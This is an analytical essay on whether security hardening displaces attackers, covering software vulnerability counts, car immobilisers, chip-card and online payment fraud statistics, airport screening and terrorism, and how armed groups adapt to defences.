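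Security specialists, including Bruce Schneier and Dan Geer, have framed the question as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Suppose a program has 20 vulnerabilities that an attacker could use. Fixing one removes 5% of the attacker's options, and a determined effort might remove them all. If the program has 20,000, fixing one makes almost no difference because the attacker can find another.

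Ablon and Bogart studied records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, provided by a group of vulnerability researchers they call BUSBY. A zero-day vulnerability is one with no publicly available fix, and an exploit is a program that takes advantage of it. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after their discovery. A quarter survived for less than a year and a half, and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the vulnerabilities in the collection in a typical year, and 40% over the whole 14 years.

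At that rate, a defender who fixes whatever flaws turn up will seldom remove the particular one an attacker has. Ablon and Bogart offer two explanations for the low overlap, and both could be true. Vulnerabilities may be so numerous that two searchers rarely find the same one, or they may be few but very hard to find. The difference matters for hardening because better search tools could eventually exhaust a small, well-hidden stock but would barely reduce a huge one.

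Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* says that the data are few and possibly unrepresentative, and that they show how often vulnerabilities became public, not how often a rival found them and kept quiet. *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reports that Brown, whose company Exodus supplies zero-days to law enforcement, told Motherboard the average life was closer to one year. The RAND data partly support his estimate, since vulnerabilities that BUSBY had bought from others lasted only 1.4 years on average.

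Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake from the overlap between two separate catches, and the same method can estimate the number of vulnerabilities. If one team finds 50 vulnerabilities, another independently finds 40, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 50 × 40 / 20 = 100. If only two are on both lists, the estimate is 1,000. The method assumes that every vulnerability is equally easy to find. When some are much easier than others, both teams find those first, and the estimate is too low. When the teams search in different ways, their lists overlap less, and the estimate is too high. Ablon and Bogart suspect that their own data overlap too little for this reason, because people who hunt for private exploits may use different techniques from those who publish what they find.

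AI could provide better evidence because defenders can use it to search the same code repeatedly and cheaply. A software maker's report that AI has found and fixed hundreds of flaws shows that earlier searches missed many, but not how many remain. A second search of the same code would be more informative. It should find far fewer flaws than the first if they are sparse, even with a stronger tool, and about as many if they are dense. To tell which is the case, outsiders would need makers to publish the results of successive searches, with the severity of each flaw.

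AI might also make attackers and defenders more likely to find the same flaws, if both use similar tools. A defender who searches first would then remove more of the flaws the attacker would have found. Much of this advantage disappears if users are slow to install the fixes, or if the attacker has a better tool.

Whether defenders can finish hardening a system also depends on how quickly new flaws appear. In an invented example, defenders find and fix 2% of a program's remaining flaws each month. If nobody changes the program, 62% of the flaws are still there after two years. If AI raises the rate to 20% a month, only about 0.5% are left. But if programmers introduce ten new flaws a month, the number of flaws settles where repairs match additions, at about 500 with the 2% rate (10 / 0.02) and about 50 with the 20% rate (10 / 0.2). In that case AI makes the program much safer, but defenders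 have to keep fixing flaws for as long as programmers keep introducing them.

Some flaws will remain however good the search becomes, because the product's maker no longer issues updates. Ablon and Bogart call these vulnerabilities "immortal", and old equipment in a hospital or a water plant may be full of them. If flaws are sparse, hardening could be nearly completed for stable programs that somebody still maintains. If they are dense, or if the code changes every week, hardening has to continue indefinitely, and its value depends on whether defenders or attackers find flaws faster.

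### Conditions for lasting protection

Near-complete coverage has the strongest support as a condition for lasting protection. West Germany protected every car within a year and saw an immediate fall in thefts, while Britain's slower approach left thieves with plenty of older, unprotected cars. Speed matters because thieves can learn to defeat a device before every car has it. Van Ours and Vollaard expect it to take about 25 years to replace almost all older Dutch cars, but thieves found a way round the immobiliser in only about ten. A drawback of complete coverage is that when millions of cars rely on the same device, one method of defeating it can work on all of them.

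Protection also lasts longer where attackers have few substitutes. German thieves could take mopeds instead of cars, and Australian men had another means available after the gas supply changed. What counts as a substitute depends on what the attacker wants. A dealer in parts for one model has less choice than a joyrider, who can take almost any car, and someone who only wants to cause damage has the most choice.

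Concealment can make up for low coverage, as it did for LoJack, which was installed in at most 2% of cars. It works as long as attackers cannot find out which targets are protected at little risk to themselves. American thieves had to risk arrest to find out whether a car had LoJack, because they learned of it when the police arrived. An attacker who could test thousands of targets without being caught would soon have a list of the unprotected ones.

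Finally, the car devices faced attackers who were slow to learn. Most were casual offenders, many of them young, who gave up when a familiar method stopped working. The few with technical skill took about a decade to defeat the immobiliser, and their method did not spread easily to other thieves. The immobiliser would have protected cars for less time if thieves had learned faster or shared the method more widely.

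## What happened to card fraud after chip cards?

Researchers can see how offenders change methods more easily with payment cards than with cars, because banks record how criminals committed each fraud. When a new device such as the card chip blocks one method, researchers can look for a rise in the others. Most card chips follow a standard called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, the companies that created it.

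### What the chip protects

A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase. A criminal can hide a reader, called a skimmer, in a cash machine or a fuel pump, record the data from each card and copy it onto a blank card. A shop's terminal cannot tell the copy from the original because both hold the same data.

A chip contains a secret key that never leaves the card. At each purchase, the chip combines the key with details such as the amount to produce a new code, which the bank that issued the card checks. A criminal who records the code can't reuse it, because the bank will reject it the second time. According to the Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, copying or reusing the information is virtually impossible. In many countries the customer must also enter a PIN, which makes a stolen card much harder to use in a shop.

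Chips are static hardening, even though their codes change with every purchase. They protect only payments at a terminal. An online shopper types in the card number, expiry date and three-digit security code, which are the same every time. Stolen details therefore remain useful for card-not-present fraud, which is mostly online but also includes phone and mail orders.

A chip also doesn't prevent counterfeit fraud in a shop whose terminal reads only the stripe. American shops had little reason to replace their terminals while banks paid for counterfeit fraud, so the card networks changed who paid. From 1 October 2015, a shop without a chip terminal bore the loss if a criminal used a counterfeit of a chip card there. The bank still paid if both sides had adopted the chip, or if neither had. Petrol stations had until October 2020. By 2022, nearly 90% of in-person payments on credit cards and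 ordinary debit cards used the chip, up from less than 5% in 2015.

This liability shift made whichever business had not adopted chip technology pay for the resulting fraud. Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas found in *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* that shops' fraud losses on in-person, signature-based payments rose sixfold. Shops lost over 9 cents per $100 on magnetic-stripe payments, but only about 0.02 cents per $100 on chip payments. This difference arose mainly because banks generally paid for fraud on chip payments under the new rule, so it does not measure how much fraud the chip prevented.

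### The early adopters

In the standard account, chips ended most counterfeiting and criminals moved online. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) presents the evidence from three countries that adopted chips before the United States did.

In the United Kingdom, which combined the chip with a PIN, counterfeit fraud had already dropped to £47.6 million by 2010 and was about half that in 2017. Most of the rest happened abroad, where criminals could presumably still find terminals that accepted a copied stripe. From 2010 to 2017, total losses on British cards rose by 55%, from £365.2 million to £566 million. Card-not-present fraud and the use of lost or stolen cards drove the increase, and by 2017 card-not-present fraud made up 72% of the total.

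The figures below continue the British series. They come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. The last column divides card-not-present losses by the number of cases.

| Year | Counterfeit losses | Card-not-present losses | Card-not-present cases | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £36.9m | £432.3m | 1.44m | £301 |
| 2017 | £24.2m | £408.4m | 1.40m | £292 |
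| 2018 | £16.3m | £506.4m | 2.05m | £247 |
| 2019 | £12.8m | £470.2m | 2.16m | £218 |
| 2020 | £8.7m | £452.6m | 2.42m | £187 |
| 2021 | £4.7m | £412.5m | 2.43m | £170 |
| 2022 | £4.7m | £395.7m | 2.22m | £178 |
| 2023 | £4.7m | £360.5m | 2.13m | £169 |
| 2024 | £3.9m | £412.5m | 2.83m | £146 |
| 2025 | £4.7m | £423.5m | 3.20m | £132 |

Counterfeiting has never recovered. France has an even longer record, because all its banks were issuing chip cards by 1994. More than twenty years later, counterfeits made up 1% of fraudulent domestic card payments there. Few of the devices in the previous section lasted so long against people with a direct financial reason to defeat them. French criminals still succeeded online, however, and in 2015 they took 0.364% of card-not-present spending.

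Australia began to adopt chips in 2008, and liability shifts followed in 2013 and 2014. Counterfeit fraud rose at first because cash machines did not have to read chips until the end of 2016, so criminals could keep using copied cards in them. It fell sharply in 2017, after that requirement took effect. Total card fraud still rose from 204 million Australian dollars in 2010 to 561 million in 2017, and 85% of the 2017 total was card-not-present fraud.

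### More fraud or more shopping?

People were also buying far more online during these years, which would have increased online fraud even if no criminal had switched from counterfeiting. On the biggest American debit card networks, the value of card-not-present payments grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, according to the Kansas City Fed. If criminals had taken a constant 0.15% of that value, the growth in payments alone would have raised losses from $0.54 billion to $2.7 billion.

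If the rate had also risen from 15 to 20 basis points, losses would have reached $3.6 billion. Of the $3.06 billion increase, $2.16 billion would have come from the growth in payments and $0.9 billion from the higher rate. Only the $0.9 billion could reflect displacement, and even that might have another cause, such as a large theft of card numbers.

In Britain, an early adopter of chip cards, card fraud rose by 55% between 2010 and 2017, but the fraud rate across all card payments fell from 7.4 to 7.0 basis points, so growth in spending can account for the whole increase. Spending growth cannot explain the increase in Australia, another early adopter, where the rate nearly doubled from 3.8 to 7.5 basis points. The best evidence for displacement comes from the 2000s, when card-not-present fraud rates rose significantly in many countries immediately after they adopted chips.

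A steady rate of online fraud doesn't prove that no criminals moved online, though. The rate could stay the same if displaced criminals arrived at the same pace as honest shoppers, or if better online defences offset their arrival.

### The American test

The United States started moving to chip cards in 2015, about a decade after many other countries. Hayashi used the Federal Reserve's debit card reports, published every two years, to see whether online fraud jumped there too. The most important figures are for dual-message networks, such as Visa and Mastercard, which send one message to approve a payment and another to settle it.

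On these networks, the card-not-present fraud rate rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, mostly before the liability shift took effect. It then rose by less than 2 basis points in the two years to 2017 and by slightly more than 2 in the two years to 2019. If chips had driven large numbers of criminals online, the rate should have risen faster after 2015, but it did not.

One of Hayashi's two explanations is that fraud in shops stayed easy, so criminals had little reason to move elsewhere. When a terminal fails to read a chip, it may read the magnetic stripe instead, so criminals made counterfeit cards with deliberately damaged chips. On dual-message networks, counterfeit fraud fell from 9.0 basis points in 2015 to 6.6 in 2017, but was back at 9.1 by 2021, compared with about 0.1 in Australia and France that year. American banks had also issued most chip cards without requiring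 a PIN. Fraud with lost or stolen cards almost tripled, from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.5 in 2021.

The other explanation is that online defences were already in place. When many countries adopted chips in the early 2000s, online shopping may have been too small to justify much spending on security. By the mid-2010s it was big business in the United States, and banks and shops had installed several tools against online fraud.

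These explanations have different implications for hardening. If fraud in shops stayed easy, the American figures are weak evidence about displacement, because the chip never really blocked the old method. If online defences were the reason, the case supports strengthening defences at the likely alternative targets in advance. We can't tell from the data how much each contributed. But counterfeiting was harder in 2017 than in 2015, and card-not-present fraud grew no faster from 2015 to 2017 than in the next two years. This is some evidence against the idea that blocked counterfeiters moved straight to online fraud.

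Hayashi's series covers only debit cards. King cites Federal Reserve estimates for all types of card, which are more consistent with displacement. Between 2015 and 2016, fraud fell from 12.2 to 9.3 basis points in person and rose from 15.5 to 18.7 for remote payments. The overall rate barely fell, as expected if most of the fraud had moved. However, a single year's change cannot show whether remote fraud was already rising at that pace, and growth in online shopping would have kept the overall rate up anyway. Still, displacement of credit card fraud may have been larger than the debit figures suggest.

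Hayashi (2026) reports in *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* that the card-not-present fraud rate on dual-message networks dipped slightly between 2019 and 2021, then rose again by 2023. On single-message networks, which grew out of cash machine systems and traditionally use PINs, the rate rose by more than 10 basis points from 2021 to 2023 and overtook the dual-message rate. However, single-message networks handled only 5% of the value of card-not-present debit payments.

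Both American rates were higher than those in Australia (19.2 basis points) and the European Economic Area (EEA) (10.3). The EEA consists of the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. The American rate was also higher for fraud in shops, at 14.2 basis points on dual-message networks, compared with 1.0 in Australia and 0.7 in the EEA.

This is some evidence against the hydraulic view of crime, under which places that had nearly eliminated fraud in shops should have had more of it online. Europe had less of both. The comparison is rough because the foreign rates include credit cards and countries differ in many other ways. Still, it suggests that the online increase after chips arrived was not permanent, and that defenders could reduce online fraud too.

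### Checking the customer online

Europe's main response to online card fraud was strong customer authentication, which requires customers to prove who they are with at least two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; or something they are, such as a fingerprint. For remote payments, the resulting code must be specific to the amount and the recipient, so a criminal who intercepts it can't use it for a different purchase. This gives online payments something like the chip's one-time code.

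French banks and shops had introduced such checks before the European Union began requiring them in 2020. By 2017, 41% of French card-not-present payments were covered by 3-D Secure, a system that asks online shoppers to confirm their identity. The fraud rate on card-not-present payments fell from 36.4 basis points to 26.0 in two years, and by 2023 the rate across the EEA was 10.3. In the United States, where shops and banks have adopted 3-D Secure less widely, the rate has gradually risen.

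According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), fraud accounted for 9.1 basis points of remote card payments in 2024 and 0.7 basis points of in-person payments. Fraud rates were about seventeen times as high for payments to recipients outside the European Economic Area (EEA) as for domestic payments. Authentication is not compulsory outside the EEA, so the gap may partly reflect its success in preventing fraud. But foreign payments may be riskier for other reasons, and some criminals probably choose foreign shops because those shops don't require authentication.

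Criminals can also use exemptions from the check. Only 40% of electronic card payments (by number, not value) went through it in 2024, partly because most contactless payments don't require it. EBA (2025) warns that newer types of fraud often target exempt payments. The average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76. The EBA and ECB think it may be this low partly because criminals try to stay below the amounts that trigger a check or attract attention.

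British criminals have increasingly attacked the check itself. Many banks text the customer a one-time passcode, and a caller posing as the bank can persuade the customer to read it out. The criminal then uses the code to make one purchase, or to add the stolen card to a digital wallet on a phone and keep spending. These scams helped push British card-not-present cases to a record 3.2 million in 2025. The European Payments Council, a banking industry body, now lists the fraudulent registration of digital wallets among the main threats to payments, according to The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report* (2026).

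The check still limited losses. The average loss per case fell from about £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, which UK Finance credits to authentication and passcodes. Criminals had to defraud more than twice as many cards to steal roughly the same amount. Across all types of card fraud, British losses fell from a little over 8p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025.

Defenders then responded to the new method with campaigns warning customers not to share passcodes. The Paypers' *UK Finance* (2026) reports that after these campaigns, card-not-present cases fell by 19% and losses by 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Six months is too short to show that the improvement will last, and the campaigns may not be its only cause.

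### Scams that victims authorise

Authentication confirms that the right person is making a payment, but it does not detect whether someone has lied to that person. In an authorised scam, the victim sends the money willingly, perhaps to a "safe account" recommended by someone posing as a bank employee, or to the seller of a car that does not exist.

These scams usually involve credit transfers, which move money directly from one bank account to another. In the EEA, fraudulent credit transfers rose by 24% in 2024 to €2.5 billion, while card fraud rose by 4% to €1.3 billion. Criminals manipulated the payer in 74% of fraudulent transfers by value, up from 65%. These figures imply that such scams grew by roughly €0.5 billion, most of that year's €602 million increase in payment fraud. Other kinds of transfer fraud fell slightly. In the second half of 2025, transfer fraud in the euro area rose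 by about 15% on a year earlier and card fraud declined marginally, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026).

The mix of scams in Britain has changed. UK Finance separates scams that redirect a payment meant for someone else, such as a solicitor, from those in which the victim pays the intended person, who turns out to be a fraudster. Banks can often catch redirected payments by checking that the name the customer enters matches the account. Redirection scams fell from over half of losses from payments that customers authorised in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. The name check doesn't help a customer who has chosen to pay a fraudulent investment firm, and losses to scams of that kind rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million.

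In the first half of 2026, losses to authorised scams rose by 22% to £316 million. Losses to unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the customer makes the payment, fell by 2% to £343.5 million. UK Finance argues that better authentication and fraud detection, including software that assesses payments as customers make them, are pushing criminals towards scams.

Displacement from unauthorised to authorised fraud is plausible, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the starting year. Between 2020 and 2025, authorised losses rose by £156 million, more than offsetting an £80 million fall in unauthorised losses. Measured from 2021, both kinds of loss fell, with authorised losses down slightly from £583 million. Scams may also have grown for reasons unrelated to card security, such as the spread of social media, which gives criminals a cheap way to find victims. The timing of losses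 is uncertain too, because victims of investment and romance scams may take years to realise they have been defrauded, and UK Finance counts a loss only once someone has confirmed the fraud.

UK Finance also has an interest in the argument, because British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised scams since October 2024, up to £85,000 per claim, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026). The banks want online platforms and phone companies to share the cost. In the EEA, by contrast, customers bore about 85% of losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, which gives banks there less financial reason to prevent this fraud.

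Like the American liability shift, reimbursement gives a business a reason to close gaps. A shop could stop paying for counterfeits by buying a chip terminal, but a bank has no equivalent device against scams. In 2025, the first full year of the British rule, authorised losses rose by 19%. Two-thirds of the cases began online, before the bank had any contact with the fraud. British banks therefore want marketplaces to verify their sellers and stop moving buyers to separate bank transfers, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m* (2026) reports. These measures would guard against scams at an earlier stage, which improvements to the payment itself cannot reach.

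## Did airport screening and fortified embassies move terrorism elsewhere?

A terrorist group that can no longer hijack aircraft may have more alternatives than a fraudster who can no longer copy cards. The fraudster still wants money, which limits the options, whereas kidnapping, bombing and assassination can all bring a terrorist group publicity or political concessions. Economists have looked for displacement after airports installed metal detectors in 1973 and after the United States increased security at its embassies in 1976 and 1985.

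### The fall in hijackings

Between 1968 and 1972, hijackers seized or tried to seize 124 US airliners. From 5 January 1973, the US government required airlines to check every passenger and all hand luggage for weapons. One hijacking took place that year, and only ten more by the third quarter of 1976.

Other things changed besides screening. The share of hijackers caught within a year had already risen from 15% in 1968 to 60% in 1972, and it was 100% from 1973 on. In February 1973, the United States and Cuba, which had been the hijackers' main destination, agreed to extradite or punish them. Some observers also thought hijacking was a worldwide fad that would have passed anyway.

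In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, Landes (1978) tried to separate these influences, using hijackings in other countries as a measure of the fad. Landes estimates that the United States would have had 19 to 23 fewer hijackings if foreign hijackings had been half as common in the peak years, and 68 to 78 fewer if the authorities had caught 80% of hijackers instead of an average of 45%. The risk of capture seems to have mattered much more than the fad.

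Landes then used the pattern up to 1972 to project that, without screening and with no further rise in the chance of capture, there would have been 41 to 60 more hijackings by the third quarter of 1976. The total would have been 14 to 19 a year, compared with the actual 3 and about 25 a year in the peak period. By these estimates, screening and the higher chance of capture explain between half and three-quarters of the fall. Landes put the cost at $3.24 million to $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented, in 1974 dollars and without counting passengers' time.

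Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, also found that new hijacking attempts became less likely once airports had metal detectors and police at their checkpoints. Their results support the idea that hijacking is contagious. If so, each time screening prevented a hijacking, it may also have prevented some imitations.

Landes counted only hijackings, so the study cannot show whether people who gave up hijacking did something else instead. Hijackers' motives suggest that many had no close substitute. In 1969, 96% of hijackers wanted to reach Cuba, some for political reasons and others to escape prosecution, and kidnapping a diplomat would not have taken them there. From late 1971, some hijackers demanded a ransom and a parachute. They could have turned to kidnapping, but only one of their 18 hijacking attempts succeeded, and these attempts had stopped by the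 end of 1972, before compulsory screening began.

There is also little sign that hijackers moved to foreign airlines. Hijackings outside the United States fell from 174 in 1968–72 to 56 in the remaining years Landes studied, and changes in American deterrence had no significant effect on them. But major airports in other countries also installed metal detectors in 1973, so any gap between American and foreign security was short-lived.

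### Why a terrorist group might switch

Enders and Sandler (2001), in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, describe a model of a terrorist group with limited resources, which it divides between attacks and legal activities such as propaganda. The gain from an attack is uncertain, so the group weighs the two possible results by their probabilities:

E(U) = π × U(success) + (1 − π) × U(failure)

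Here π is the probability of success, and U is the value the group places on its position after each result. If an attack fails, the group may lose members, weapons and money.

The group must also choose among kinds of attack. It does best when an extra dollar spent on any kind would bring the same expected gain. According to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023), defensive measures are meant to raise the cost of attacks or lower their chance of success. Either change makes the kind of attack being defended against a worse use of the group's money, so it shifts resources to other kinds.

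In an invented example, a terrorist group has 12 units of resources. A hijacking takes 4 units and brings a gain of 12, a kidnapping takes 3 and brings 6, and propaganda brings 1 for every unit put into it. The group does best by carrying out three hijackings, for a total gain of 36. If metal detectors are installed and a hijacking then takes 16 units, more than the group has, it does best by carrying out four kidnappings, for a gain of 24. It makes one more attack than before but gains a third less. If bodyguards also raised the resources needed for a kidnapping to 8 units, the group would do best to put everything into propaganda.

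Protecting one target can also reduce attacks on others. If training a team for hijackings also prepares it to seize embassies, a group that gives up hijacking may seize fewer embassies too. Economists call such attacks complements.

### Separating a policy from a trend

To test the model, Enders and Sandler count attacks in each quarter and estimate how the count changed when a policy began. A simple version of their equation is:

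y(t) = a + b × y(t − 1) + c × D(t) + error

The number of attacks in a quarter is y(t), and y(t − 1) is the number in the quarter before, which is included because high-attack quarters tend to follow one another. D is 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards, so c measures the immediate change in attacks when the policy starts. A fraction b of each quarter's change carries over into the next, so the long-run effect is c / (1 − b).

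A vector autoregression has one such equation for each kind of attack, and each equation includes the recent numbers of every kind. Researchers can use it to estimate how kidnappings changed after airports installed metal detectors, while accounting for recent numbers of kidnappings, hijackings and other attacks.

The weakness of this method is that D marks only a date, so the estimate of c also includes the effect of any other lasting change that began at the same time. The treaty with Cuba, for example, came six weeks after compulsory screening, in the same quarter, so quarterly data can't separate their effects.

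### Detectors, embassies and assassinations

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used vector autoregression to study transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988. An attack is transnational if it involves people, targets or institutions from more than one country. They found that metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats but increased assassinations and other kinds of hostage-taking, including kidnappings and barricade missions, in which attackers occupy a building and hold the people inside. In the long run, fortifying embassies reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations.

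In NSF's *Game Theorist Describes Unintended Consequences of U.S. Counterterrorism Policies*, Sandler explained the embassy result by saying that attackers killed officials and military personnel outside the protected compounds instead. Barricade missions at embassies had usually injured nobody, so this change would be a clear case of malign displacement, meaning a shift to more harmful attacks.

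Enders said in Bocchino's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* that other complex attacks, such as kidnappings, replaced hijackings one for one, and that metal detectors therefore left the total number of terrorist incidents unchanged.

Enders and Sandler (2001) estimated the effects on an important category, fatal transnational incidents. The table shows the estimated immediate change in the number of these incidents per quarter. The estimates in the second column use three and a half more years of data.

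| Measure | Data from 1970 to mid-1996 | Data from 1970 to end of 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors, 1973 | +5.62 | +4.71 |
| Embassy security, 1976 | −0.26 | −0.48 |
| Embassy security, 1985 | −5.92 | −4.91 |

In the first set of estimates, the long-run effect of metal detectors is about 9.5 more fatal incidents a quarter (5.62 / (1 − b), where b is 0.406). With the longer data, their effect is only borderline statistically significant. The estimates for 1976 are too close to zero to show any effect.

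The rise in fatal incidents is weak evidence of displacement because of its timing. In Enders and Sandler's more flexible model, the number of fatal incidents climbs steadily from about 8 a quarter at the end of 1972 to 22 in the third quarter of 1976. American airports had installed detectors by early 1973, and major foreign airports took about a year. Terrorists might have needed time to prepare other attacks, but a rise that continued for more than two years after that probably had other causes as well. Enders and Sandler attribute the peaks of 1976 and 1977 mainly to Palestinian groups and left-wing European ones.

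They also tried a model with no policies, in which terrorism moved between a high and a low state. It fitted the fatal incidents better than the models that included metal detectors and embassy security. They remain confident that the detectors greatly reduced hijackings, but concede that the effect on fatal incidents as a whole is less certain.

The embassy results are also hard to interpret. If fortification mainly replaced harmless occupations with assassinations, total fatal incidents should have increased after 1985, but they fell even though assassinations increased. The new security may have prevented other deadly attacks, or something else may have reduced terrorism at about the same time.

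### Combining the studies

A 2006 meta-analysis of counterterrorism research by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley included five studies of airport security. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime prevention measures, Lum and colleagues estimated that tighter airport security reduced hijackings by about 6.25 per time period (three months in Enders and Sandler's work) but increased other events, such as assassinations, bombings and hostage-taking, by about 6.8. When they combined hijackings with other events, they found no statistically significant effect.

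The closeness of 6.25 and 6.8 may be a coincidence, although it looks very much like one-for-one substitution. Both figures are weighted averages of results from different studies, and the second combines categories that can overlap, since an assassination may also be counted as a fatal event. Subtracting one from the other therefore does not give the net change in attacks after the detectors were introduced. The combined effect was not statistically significant, so the overall change could have been zero, a moderate fall or a moderate rise.

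The fall in hijackings and the rise in other attacks are also unlikely to involve the same people. Many of the hijackers who disappeared from American airports in 1973 had wanted a flight to Cuba, and few of them can have become assassins. Some of the extra attacks elsewhere must therefore have come from people who had not been planning to hijack anything. This would be consistent with a general increase in political violence during the 1970s that would have happened even without metal detectors.

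Four of the five studies covered 1968 to 1988, and the other covered 1970 to 1996, so none covers the airport security introduced after 2001. Because the periods overlap, the studies probably counted many of the same attacks, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

### Following the groups that had hijacked

One way to deal with the problem of different attackers is to study only groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors were installed. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) did this with the Global Terrorism Database, looking separately at methods of attack, types of target and weapons, and found a mix of displacement and diffusion of benefits.

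Hsu and Apel argue that displacement is far from inevitable and often depends on the features of an attack, as studies of ordinary crime had suggested. For instance, a group that hijacked planes to take hostages could use the same guns and people to seize a building, but seizing a building would not help a group that hijacked planes to reach another country.

Their choice of groups makes it more likely that any displacement was real, but it leaves out groups that formed after 1973 and might have hijacked planes if airports had stayed open to them. The database starts in 1970, so it has only three years of attacks before the detectors for comparison.

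Researchers also disagree partly because they categorize attacks differently. A switch from hijacking to kidnapping counts as displacement if researchers treat the two as separate categories, but as no change if they group both as hostage-taking. Hsu and Apel used three sets of categories, which gave them more chances to find both displacement and diffusion.

Counts of attacks, like counts of crimes, also ignore how much harm each one does. *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11* (Gaibulloev and Sandler, 2019) reports that the attacks of 11 September 2001 killed as many people as all transnational terrorism from 1988 through 2000, yet a count of incidents includes them only as four hijackings. If airport screening prevents even one attack on that scale, it could be well worth having even if several kidnappings replaced it, but a study of quarterly counts would still make it look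 like a failure.

### Did attacks become deadlier after 2001?

Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, used data from 1994 to 2013 to test whether the large increase in security in the United States after September 2001 pushed terrorists towards American targets abroad. They found that attacks on American targets fell significantly both inside and outside the country. They argue that most foreign groups hostile to the United States are involved in local conflicts and mainly attack non-American targets close to home, so tighter American security hardly affected them and they had no need to find other targets.

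This is good evidence against simple displacement from American soil to American targets abroad. It is weaker evidence of what hardening achieved, because wars, arrests and better intelligence followed the same date. It also doesn't cover attacks on other countries, and Gaibulloev and Sandler think stronger defences in the United States and other rich countries may have displaced planned attacks to less secure ones.

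The attacks that continued were more often deadly. A study summarised by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, found an 18% increase in fatal attacks on American targets abroad, excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, after September 2001. The share of attacks that caused only injuries or no casualties fell. The share of attacks on non-American targets that killed people did not change significantly, so a worldwide trend towards deadlier terrorism probably does not explain the increase.

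A rise in the share of attacks that are fatal does not show whether deaths have increased. Suppose there are 100 attacks a year, 30 of them fatal. If security deters 40 amateurs whose attacks would have harmed nobody, 30 of the remaining 60 attacks are fatal, so the share rises from 30% to 50% without any extra deaths. But if attackers respond to security by preparing more violent attacks, deaths could rise even while the number of attacks falls.

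A 2016 attack on Istanbul's main airport shows how a group can become more violent when it meets a barrier. Passengers there go through metal detectors at the terminal entrance, while most American airports let anyone into the building. *Does More Security at Airports Make Us Safer* (Buchanan, Daniel and Pearce, 2016) reports that, according to Turkish officials, screening first turned the attackers away, and they came back with long-range weapons. The checkpoint had detected the attackers, but it could not stop them from fighting their way past it.

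### Reducing what attackers can spend

Enders concluded from his work with Sandler that defensive policies "do little to thwart terrorism", because terrorists look for the least protected target and no democracy can guard everything. He recommended freezing terrorists' assets and reducing their numbers, which would limit every kind of attack. This follows from Enders and Sandler's model, in which a group with fewer resources can carry out fewer attacks. But his conclusion about defence is too strong, because the same model implies that a group forced to switch to another kind of attack achieves less with the same resources, even if it carries out as many attacks.

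Measures against attackers can also fail. In *Assessing the impact of terrorist-thwarting policies*, Enders, Sandler and Cauley found that the American air raid on Libya in 1986 temporarily increased attacks on American and British targets. According to Gaibulloev and Sandler, restrictions on terrorist finance after 2001 strained al-Qaida and its affiliates at first, but terrorist groups fairly soon found new income, such as kidnapping ransoms, and other ways to move money.

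## How do armed groups learn to defeat security measures?

Counts of attacks can show that terrorists switched targets or methods, but not how they worked out what to do after a defence stopped them. RAND's *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (2007), by Brian Jackson, Peter Chalk and others, examines this in four cases: Palestinian groups such as Hamas; Jemaah Islamiyah, an Islamist network in Southeast Asia; the Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka; and the Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland for about thirty years. It draws on published accounts and on interviews with police, former soldiers and officials.

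### Five kinds of defence and four ways round them

RAND sorts defensive technology into five classes by its intended effect on the attacker. Walls and barriers belong to the "denial" class. The table gives one group's response to each class.

| Class | What defenders do | How a group responded |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Watch people and vehicles, check identities, keep databases | Jemaah Islamiyah crossed borders on false documents |
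| Prevention | Disable weapons, cut off money and materials | Jemaah Islamiyah sought to move money through countries with looser controls |
| Denial | Fortify and guard targets | Hamas and the IRA sought mortars, which fire over walls |
| Response | Defuse bombs, treat casualties | The IRA used hoaxes to overload Belfast's bomb disposal teams |
| Investigation | Analyse evidence, identify attackers | The IRA bombed Northern Ireland's forensic laboratory in 1992 |

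Across all five classes, RAND finds four basic strategies.

- Change practices: security forces in Sri Lanka tried to recognise suicide attackers from a profile, so the Tamil Tigers chose people who did not fit it.
- Change technology: the IRA developed weapons that could pierce armour after the security forces strengthened their vehicles.
- Avoid the defence: after London protected its financial district with checkpoints and cameras, the IRA staged later attacks outside the protected area.
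- Attack the defence: the IRA used a confidential police telephone line, set up for informants, to lure officers into ambushes.

Groups often combine these strategies. Jemaah Islamiyah dealt with border controls by using false documents, choosing forms of transport with weaker checks, and crossing where there were no checks.

Statistical studies of displacement can detect the third strategy, and sometimes the second, but would usually miss the first. When the Tigers sent an attacker who did not fit the profile, the target and the type of attack stayed the same, so a count of attacks by type would show no change. Attackers may therefore have adapted even when a study finds little displacement.

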